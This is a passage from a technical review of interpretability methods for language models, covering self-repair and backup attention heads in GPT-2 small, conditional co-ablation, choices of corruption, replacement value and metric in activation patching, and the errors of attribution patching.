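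If the original logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide.

Self-repair also occurs when ablating a component stops later components from counteracting it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the self-repair in the last MLP block, but the neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

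The negative name movers play a similar role in the IOI task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed to these two heads, 10.7 and 11.10. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more generally that components already oppose each other in the intact model. On IOI, it finds seven heads whose response fits its proposed law, and all seven counteract other heads. If the logit recovers only because an opposing head has less to oppose, the model need not contain a spare copy of the name movers.

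Rushing and Nanda do see signs that the backup name movers are spare copies of the name movers. On more general text, the backups sometimes move names even without any ablation. They also start to do so on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal, which the name movers' output normally cancels before the backups can act on it. Rushing and Nanda caution that this can't be a general account, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements.

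### Conditional Co-Ablation

Gong and colleagues developed a method for finding the components that compensate when particular components are removed. Their main test again uses the IOI circuit, on prompts where GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 2.57. They ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero.

| Ablated heads | Sum of the single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
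| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Subtracting the rows shows that each group hides much of the other's effect. Removing the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers are intact and by 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28) when they have already been removed. Removing the name movers lowers it by 0.28 with the backups in place and by 1.00 without them. About half of the original logit difference remains after all eleven heads are removed, so the two groups together don't account for the whole preference for "Mary".

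Removing the name movers changes the direct effects far more than it changes the output. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52 to the logit difference, the eight heads labelled as backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. Without the name movers, the backups' contribution rises by 1.11 to 1.68, and the other heads' contribution rises by 1.16 to 0.39. The backups therefore provide only about half of the compensation among attention heads.

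Conditional Co-Ablation, or CoAx, starts from a set S of components that the researcher already knows, here the three name movers. It then scores every other component u by how much its effect grows when S is missing:

score of u = E(effect of u with S ablated) − E(effect of u with S intact).

E measures the size of a change in the model's full list of logits. If v_i is the change in the logit of token i, and p_i is that token's probability in the clean run, then

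E(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_i v_i,

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the changes, with likely tokens counting more. Raising every logit by the same amount gives E = 0, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. E has no sign, so a high score means that a component now affects the output more, whether for better or worse. The researcher needs two patched runs per candidate and no list of right answers.

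### Why a score from the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail completely. Their example has a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with activation 1. The variable q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. The model's logits are

base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w,

where w is the change that favours the right answer. In the intact model q = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b changes nothing, and neither does a slight adjustment to it. The same is true of n, which isn't in the formula. Every score based on a component's activation, its ablation effect or the output's sensitivity to it must therefore rate b and n equally.

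With the primary set removed, q = 0 and the bracket equals b. The backup now supplies all of w, so ablating the backup as well removes w from the output. Ablating n still doesn't change the output.

The proof doesn't rule out measurements on the intact model that relate one component to another. One such measurement ranks heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers across prompts, and it finds the backups almost as well as CoAx does. The proof's example also assumes a perfectly dormant backup, whereas the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small add 0.57 to the logit difference even in the intact model.

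### How well the method works

To test CoAx, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how high the eight documented backups ranked. They report the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. CoAx scored 0.941, ranking the backup higher in about 1,000 of the 1,064 possible pairs. Among the methods that score heads one at a time in the intact model, the best was a gradient-based estimate of each head's effect, which reached 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their effect before the removal, gave 0.758.

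The top of the list is less impressive. Four of the eight backups are in the first eight places, and about six are in the first twenty.

The result depends on which heads are ablated. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random groups of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Ablating these groups instead of the name movers gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, since holding the normalisation at its clean values raised the score to 0.983.

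The test may be circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by ablating the name movers, which is also the first step of CoAx. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only measurements from the intact model, such as which heads attend to "Mary" and can copy a name. On the five heads in that list, CoAx scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

Another experiment tested whether the method can complete a circuit, which should then react to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. In an incomplete version of the IOI circuit, the change in logit difference differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from the CoAx ranking reduced this error to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the ablation reduced it to 0.18. Only one of those eight was a documented backup,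 so a circuit can pass this test with the wrong heads.

The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues ablated the four strongest induction heads and then ten more that CoAx had picked. This hurt the models' ability to continue a repeated sequence 1.9 to 22 times as much as when the ten heads were picked at random. Picking the ten by the gradient-based score from the intact model worked about equally well, with damage averaging 6.86 times that from random heads across families, compared with 6.70 for CoAx. No one has documented the backups in these models, so the test doesn't show whether the heads CoAx picked were dormant or had mattered all along.

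### Which backup heads change

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each of the eight backups separately, before and after ablating the three name movers. The table gives the drop in logit difference from ablating each head.

| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Effect with the name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.113 | +0.098 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.110 | +0.127 |
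| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.177 | +0.274 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.052 | +0.312 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.045 | +0.111 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | +0.336 | +0.364 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" | −0.359 | +0.237 |

When the name movers are removed, three of the four backup heads that resemble them barely change in their effect on the task. Among the backup heads, the effect increases most for 10.2, which copies both names, and 11.2, which hurts the task while the name movers are present. The effect of negative name mover 10.7 changes even more, from −1.25 to +0.27.

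Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, produce the same output with or without the name movers, so they could not have taken over by changing what they do. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and layer 10 comes after layer 9, so 9.0 and 9.7 never receive a name mover's output. They could still make the original list because Wang and colleagues ranked heads by their direct influence after the ablation, without requiring that this influence had grown.

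These results seem hard to reconcile with a score of 0.941 for the same eight heads. One difference is the replacement value. Gong and colleagues used zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from prompts with three unrelated names. Zeros tend to shrink the residual stream the most, which encourages rescaling. However, CoAx scored 0.974 with average activations and 0.961 with activations from other IOI prompts. Neither replacement is exactly the same as using unrelated names, but the ranking doesn't seem to depend much on which replacement is used.

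The metric is a likelier explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the logit difference between the two names, whereas CoAx counts changes to every token. Gong and colleagues found that, for each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect measured by E lies in the direction that separates the two names. A head such as 10.10 could therefore grow considerably by their measure while its effect on the logit difference stays near 0.1. The sign of the effect also matters. When head 11.2 goes from hurting to helping, its effect on the logit difference rises by 0.60 but shrinks in magnitude.

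The area under the curve also depends only on how the heads rank. If most of the other 133 heads don't grow at all, a backup that grows slightly will still rank above them.

So both studies may be right. Both show that heads on the list matter more once the name movers are removed, including head 10.6, whose direct effect rises from 0.07 to 0.21 in Gong and colleagues' experiment. But the claim that the heads most like name movers are the ones that replace them doesn't hold up. Applying both metrics to the same patched runs, head by head, would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the metric.

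### Is a dormant backup responsible for the behaviour?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the component that produces it in the intact network or with the circuits that compensate after an ablation. Philosophers call this problem preemption. Suppose two people throw stones at a bottle, and the first stone breaks it a moment before the second would have. Most people would say that the first throw broke the bottle, even though it would have broken anyway.

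On this view a dormant backup, like the second stone, is not responsible, because it adds nothing to the output in the intact run and removing it changes nothing. McGrath and colleagues suggest turning to Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality, which offers a way to make this intuition precise. In one version, a researcher may hold other parts of the system at their actual values and check whether the outcome depends on the candidate component. If the backups are held at their dormant outputs, the behaviour depends on the name movers. It does not depend on a dormant backup, whichever other parts are held fixed, because the name movers keep producing the answer.

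Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond to the ablation.

The argument for calling the backups responsible is that people want an explanation to predict what happens when they remove components. Someone who deletes the name movers to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences will find that it still completes them, and an account that omits the backups can't predict this. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion reflects the same idea by requiring a circuit to behave like the full model when any of the circuit's parts are removed from both. Gong and colleagues go further and argue that an explanation of a self-repairing model has to describe how responsibility shifts when a part fails.

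This standard could include too many heads, since many might matter after enough others are removed. A claim about a backup therefore has to specify which missing components the backup compensates for. "Head 10.2 supports the answer when the three name movers are missing" is a testable statement about the model. It is also compatible with the name movers producing most of the answer when they are present.

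The backups in GPT-2 small are a less clear-cut case than the second stone because, as a group, they are already active in the intact model. Ablating all eight there lowers performance by 0.30, slightly more than the 0.28 for the three name movers, so they share responsibility for the normal behaviour even on the stricter view. Head 11.2 is an exception because it works against the right answer in the intact model.

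## The corrupted prompt, the replacement value and the metric

Gong et al. and Vaidyanathan et al. drew different conclusions about the same eight backup heads, probably because they used different metrics. The metric, the corrupted prompt and the replacement value determine which difference between two runs a patch can reveal. So although they don't change how many components a researcher patches, they determine how wide a window or how large a group must be before an effect appears.

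In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL by hiding the subject either with noise, as in causal tracing, or by overwriting its token vectors with a constant vector trained for this purpose. They then restored attention outputs at the last token of the prompt. The best window of five layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability with noise and 42.6% with the constant. With the constant, layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone, so finding them no longer required a window.

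The comparison somewhat favours the constant, because Li and Janson trained it to make restoration work as well as possible. This training doesn't explain why the layers that seem not to matter scored lower with the constant than with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

### The main options

| Choice | Option | What the researcher does |
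|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Gaussian noise | Adds random numbers to the vectors of chosen tokens |
| | Token replacement | Swaps chosen tokens for similar ones, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower" |
| | Unrelated prompt | Changes every relevant token, such as all three names in an IOI sentence |
| Replacement value | Zero | Sets the component's output to zero |
| | Mean | Uses the component's average output over many prompts |
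| | Resampled | Uses its output on another prompt, either random or matched |
| Metric | Probability | Measures the probability of the right answer |
| | Logit difference | Subtracts a wrong answer's logit from the right answer's |
| | KL divergence | Compares the probabilities of all tokens with those in the clean run |

If p_i is the probability of token i in the clean run and q_i its probability in another run, the KL divergence is the sum of p_i · log(p_i / q_i) over all tokens. It is zero when the two runs give identical predictions.

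### Noise compared with token replacement

Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment using both noise and token replacement to corrupt the prompt. When they restored five MLP blocks at a time at the subject's last token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while token replacement produced hardly any peak, whichever metric they used. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

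On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise, by a factor of up to four, and on multiplication the two gave almost the same result. Because the difference depends on the task, a reader can't correct a published plot for the type of corruption.

Meng and colleagues had checked whether their results depended on the form of the corruption by varying the noise. They tried uniform noise, noise matched to the mean and covariance of real token vectors, and noise that also covered the token after the subject. The effects became smaller but the pattern remained. Noise with one standard deviation instead of three lowered the answer's probability too little for tracing to work. None of these checks replaced the subject with another one or used the logit difference, so they don't address the gap that Zhang and Nanda found.

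On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary". They restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

| Metric | Corruption | Heads that seem to help | Heads that seem to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
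| Logit difference | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Probability | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | Noise | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Four heads (5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7) appear in every row. How much the results differ between the two corruptions depends on the metric. With the logit difference, only duplicate-token head 3.0 appears under one corruption and not the other. With the other metrics, name mover 9.9 and S-inhibition head 8.10 are also missing under noise.

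Noise also makes a helpful head look harmful. Head 0.10 is one of the duplicate-token heads, which normally signal the repeated name. Under noise its effect was negative by all three metrics, and large enough to be detected by two of them. Zhang and Nanda point out that this head reads the noisy token vectors directly, and that its attention to the first "John" largely disappears in the corrupted run. The lost attention explains why the signal is missing, but doesn't explain why restoring it would hurt. Later heads may respond badly to a clean signal that arrives with a noisy token.

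Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information. In the clean run, the name movers' average attention to "Mary" is 0.58. Under noise, it falls to 0.26, and their attention to the first "John" is 0.21. This near-even split is weak evidence of disruption, because a model that lacked only the information about which name was repeated might also divide its attention evenly.

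A second, more convincing experiment restored the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers. This closed the whole gap in logit difference under token replacement (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). If noise had removed only the information these heads carry, restoring them should have worked equally well in both cases.

Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem on the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". When measured by logit difference, three of the five helpful heads are the same under noise and token replacement, although noise also produces three apparently harmful heads that replacement doesn't. Their description of the heads detected under the two corruptions as mostly disjoint therefore overstates the disagreement for this metric. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists, but don't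 claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

### Which token the researcher corrupts

Name movers 9.6 and 10.0 are missing from every row of the IOI table. Zhang and Nanda found them by corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead, either with noise or by substituting unrelated names, and leaving the second "John" unchanged. Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric then detected all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). The sixth, token replacement with probability as the metric, detected only 9.9. No combination detected an S-inhibition head.

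The results differ because the two corruptions remove different information. When only the second name changes, both runs contain "Mary" and "John", but the corrupted run lacks the information that "John" is the repeated name. Restoring an S-inhibition head can then redirect several name movers at once, which probably makes any single name mover look less important. When the first two names change, the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary", so redirecting the name movers cannot restore the answer. Only a head whose output carries the name itself can do that.

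The choice of token can therefore substitute for a change in granularity. A researcher using the first corruption might have to restore the name movers as a group to notice their importance, while restoring them one at a time is enough with the second.

Heimersheim and Nanda list other ways to corrupt an IOI sentence. The clean version has the names "John and Mary … John".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
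|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Who the indirect object is, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | Who the indirect object is, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of the above |

A head that tracks only the position of the indirect object could matter in the first comparison and have no effect in the second. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". The study uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one with a different symbol for the right option and one with different content.

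Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes when searching for components. These keep interactions small and help narrow down what each component does. To confirm a proposed circuit, they advise varying everything the circuit should handle.

### Probability and the logit difference

The metric can change which token appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLP blocks at every token of the factual prompts and summed the effects over all layers. They divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens.

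| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Measured by probability, the last token has by far the largest effect. Measured by logit difference, it leads only slightly with token replacement, and the middle tokens have larger effects with noise. The function that turns logits into probabilities is nonlinear, which can produce such a gap. Suppose the logit difference is −4 in the corrupted run, and that restoring the last token adds 4 while restoring a middle token adds 3. The last token's effect is then 1.33 times as large in logits. With only two possible answers, restoring the last token raises the probability of the correct one from 0.018 to 0.500, while restoring the middle token raises it to 0.269, so the last token's effect is 1.92 times as large in probability.

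Probability can also miss harmful heads, because it can't fall below zero. On the IOI task with token replacement, the corrupted run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.03. The average effect of restoring a head is 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. To count as harmful, a head must therefore have an effect below

0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027.

The lowest possible effect is −0.03, so the head has to cut the probability from 0.03 to less than 0.003 to be detected. Negative name mover 11.10 cuts it only to about 0.008, an effect of −0.022, so it goes undetected.

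A helpful head passes the threshold if its effect is above 0.033, which means raising the probability from 0.03 to above 0.063. In log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), this is a change of about 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for the harmful head. The same threshold is therefore roughly three times as strict for harmful heads, though these figures treat all prompts as average.

The problem gets worse as the corruption gets stronger. With three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" falls to 0.0005, and Zhang and Nanda detected neither negative name mover by probability, though the logit difference still revealed both. Under noise, the probability is 0.13, which is high enough for the probability metric to detect both heads.

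Accuracy is even less sensitive. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on sums, where the model got 0.0% right, and on copying four-word sequences, where it got 99.5% right. Ablation can't lower an accuracy of zero, and a large loss of confidence may leave every answer unchanged when accuracy is near 100%. The log probability of the right answer can still change in both cases.

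The logit difference has weaknesses too. A patch can raise it just by damaging whatever favours the wrong answer, as in the landmark example. The result also depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses. Corrupting a prompt with noise doesn't provide a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the matching token-replacement prompt.

KL divergence avoids this choice but also counts changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ.

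### What to put in place of an ablated component

A component's output on prompt x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over many prompts and δ(x) is the part specific to x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both parts while mean ablation removes only δ(x). If a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, mean ablation has no effect, even if the model fails without that vector.

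Zero ablation shows that such a head matters, but the ablation itself can also cause damage. Later layers may have adapted during training to a value close to μ, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. In pilot experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore used zero ablation, but treated large drops only as evidence that the model depends on the heads in some form.

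Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model's performance: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and "spoofing", which inserts misleading information. For example, an activation from a sentence about Alice can make later layers behave as if Alice were in the prompt. To measure deletion alone, they look for the constant output that does the least damage.

Let g(a) be the average change in the model's predictions when the component's output is fixed at a for every prompt in the task. Zero ablation gives g(0) and mean ablation gives g(μ). Replacing the output with one from a randomly drawn prompt gives an average of g over the component's natural outputs. Optimal ablation uses the value a* that minimizes g, so its effect is never larger than that of the other methods. Since all these methods remove all information about the current prompt, Li and Janson attribute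 any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of random resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. So for a typical head or MLP block, most of the effect under the older methods came from the replacement value. The component ranking from optimal ablation was also closer to the ranking from ablation with matched prompts (a rank correlation of 0.907) than the rankings from zero ablation (0.590) or mean ablation (0.825) were.

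Like mean ablation, optimal ablation assigns no importance to a component whose useful output is always the same, because a* is then that output. It also requires training a new constant for each set of ablated components, which Li and Janson consider infeasible for search methods that test many candidate circuits. This limits its use for comparing groups.

For components with very large effects, the replacement value may matter little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 points with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the random variation between samples. These heads therefore matter under both methods, but a search with mean ablation might have selected a different five.

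A programming mistake can have a larger effect than the choice of replacement value. A GPT-2 attention block combines the outputs of its heads in a final projection. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the block's output after this projection, when the slice already contained contributions from all heads. On the copying task, the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

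### States that no input produces

Some researchers object that patching puts the network into states that never occur on real inputs. Noise and zeros do this most obviously, but values from a real prompt can too, because the patched component then reflects one prompt and the rest of the network another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. They prove that such a pair exists for any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

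An unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It is misleading if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that answers "A" if the sum of three units is positive and "B" otherwise. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The third unit gives 0 for both natural A inputs, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and for both natural B inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn a B into an A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit gives 0.5 while the other two give 0. The network now answers "A", but only through a unit it never uses for natural A inputs.

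One proposed safeguard is to check how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. The lengths are within the natural range, but the similarities may not be, because a value above 0.99 could still be below the 0.997 that 95% of natural pairs reach.

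*reward-lens* automates such a check. It flags an activation whose Mahalanobis distance, a distance scaled by the natural variation in each direction, is greater than 2. It then labels the activation pernicious if the patch had a sizeable effect and harmless otherwise. As written, the threshold is too low for activations with many dimensions, because a natural activation drawn from a normal distribution in d dimensions has a distance of about √d, or 8 for a vector of 64 numbers.

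Direct evidence also indicates that distance is a poor guide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off revealed which patches had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying patches that had succeeded through a planted pathway, because those patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than patches that had worked through the model's own mechanism.

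Liu and Chen propose looking at the later layers instead. They rerun the patched model while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their natural range, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

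They applied the test to the same models without planted pathways and found that no successful ordinary patch depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. These patches replaced the whole residual-stream state at one token with the state from a matched prompt, on IOI and two other tasks. The main exception among all their interventions came when they searched for a direction to patch in Qwen2.5-7B after excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. On subject-verb agreement, about 30% of the successful patches from this search looked suspicious.

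The test could still have missed unnatural combinations, since it detected at most 2.6% of the planted ones. Liu and Chen also didn't test noise, zero ablation or patches of single heads in the unmodified models. Their result therefore supports using matched prompts but doesn't show that the other methods are safe.

Grant and colleagues try to prevent the problem when the researcher trains the intervention, for example to learn which directions to patch. They add a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a small artificial task, this reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. An ordinary patch has nothing to train, so the researcher can apply this idea only by choosing the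 prompts and replacement values more carefully.

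## Layers, heads, neurons and directions as the unit of patching

Most of the experiments so far patched layers, blocks or attention heads. Researchers also patch much smaller units, down to single neurons and directions in the activations. Patching smaller units can give more specific results, but those results vary more from prompt to prompt, and there are usually too many units to patch one by one.

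### From layers to directions

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, shows how quickly the number of candidates grows. The counts are for a single token position.

| Unit | What one patch replaces | Number in Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | Everything written at that token so far | 26 |
| Attention or MLP block | The output of one block | 52 |
| Attention head | One head's share of an attention block's output | 208 |
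| MLP neuron | One of the 9,216 numbers inside an MLP block | 239,616 |
| Learned feature | One of 16,384 learned directions in a layer's residual stream | 425,984 |
| Arbitrary direction | The stream's value along any line in its 2,304 dimensions | Unlimited |

An MLP block's output is a sum with one term per neuron, the neuron's activation times a fixed vector. Patching a block of 9,216 neurons replaces every term, while patching a single neuron replaces one. Patching the whole block can hide neurons whose effects cancel. If restoring one neuron adds 2 to the logit difference and restoring another subtracts 1.8, restoring the whole block adds only 0.2, so the block looks unimportant. When many neurons share a function, patching them one at a time can miss it. If 1,000 neurons add 0.002 each, restoring the block adds 2, but no single neuron stands out.

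Neurons may also be the wrong way to divide up a block. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, so one neuron may contribute to several unrelated features. Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus a remainder. The features in the table come from the residual stream, so they are not subdivisions of the neurons. Patching a feature leaves the remainder unchanged, and the remainder can be large. On the prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, it made up 6% of the variance at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B and 53% at layer 22.

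### Estimating effects with gradients

Patching every neuron of Gemma-2-2B takes 239,616 runs for one token of one prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all of these effects at once. For a restoration, the estimate is

effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · g,

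where g is the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes with the activation in the corrupted run. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and then makes one backward pass, which computes g for every activation. For each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times as fast as patching.

The formula treats the rest of the network as linear. Suppose the output depends on an activation a as Y = a + 0.1a², and a is 0 in the corrupted run. The gradient there is 1.

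| Clean value of a | Estimated effect | True effect | Error as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 29% |

In general, if δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the first error term, and the remaining error can grow with the cube of δ. This explains why Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations such as head outputs but bad for the residual stream, where δ combines the changes of all earlier components. Fortunately, the residual stream also takes the fewest runs to patch exactly, at 26 per token in Gemma-2-2B.

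Because attribution patching is linear, its estimate for an MLP block always equals the sum of its estimates for the block's neurons, and its estimate for an attention block equals the sum for its heads. Exact effects need not add up this way, because components interact. A researcher who uses only attribution patching will therefore miss any difference between a block's exact effect and the sum of its neurons' exact effects.

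### When the estimates fail

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two ways attribution patching misses important components. The first occurs when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and its weight on the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 5 in the unpatched run. The weight is 0.993 and its slope is only 0.0066. If a patch lowers z to −2, the estimated change in the weight is −7 × 0.0066 = −0.05, but the true change is −0.87. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them.

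The second problem is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1. The proposed remedy is to repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and to average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking one of the two opposing paths increases an estimate that was small only because they cancelled.

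How well attribution patching works can also depend on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the attention outputs of two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Attribution patching and exact patching had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. When they reversed a direction in the instruction, such as "left" to "right", the estimates for several layers of π0.5 were close to zero while the exact effects were clearly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25, so they explain only part of the failure. With so few layers to test, exact patching would have been feasible without the approximation.

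The size of the error also varies widely in language models. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with exact patches for 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives the lowest and highest error across models.

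| Task | Models | No correction | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 15–22% | 6–47% | 3–18% |
| Completing a year | 4 | 7–44% | 0.6–34% | 7–23% (three models) |
| Factual recall | 5 | 42–69% | 36–66% | 32–64% |

Factual recall has the largest errors, and they shrink least. The corruption method may partly explain this. For factual recall and year completion, Zhang and Wang replaced one token with a random one, while for IOI they swapped the names.

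### Correcting the estimates

The corrections in the table add the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. Computing it takes one extra backward pass and doesn't require the full matrix H. This term reflects the curvature of the entire network after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between that curvature and the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, so a researcher can't judge an estimate from the component alone.

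A single correction can overshoot when δ is large. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into K smaller steps, each with its own gradient and correction, divides the bound on the remaining error by K². Using five steps reduced the error to 18%.

Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the correction to the original estimate as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and about two thirds of those warnings were false alarms.

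These errors can change which components are included in a circuit. Previous-token head 4.11 in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest exact effect on IOI in the experiment, but attribution patching understated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th.

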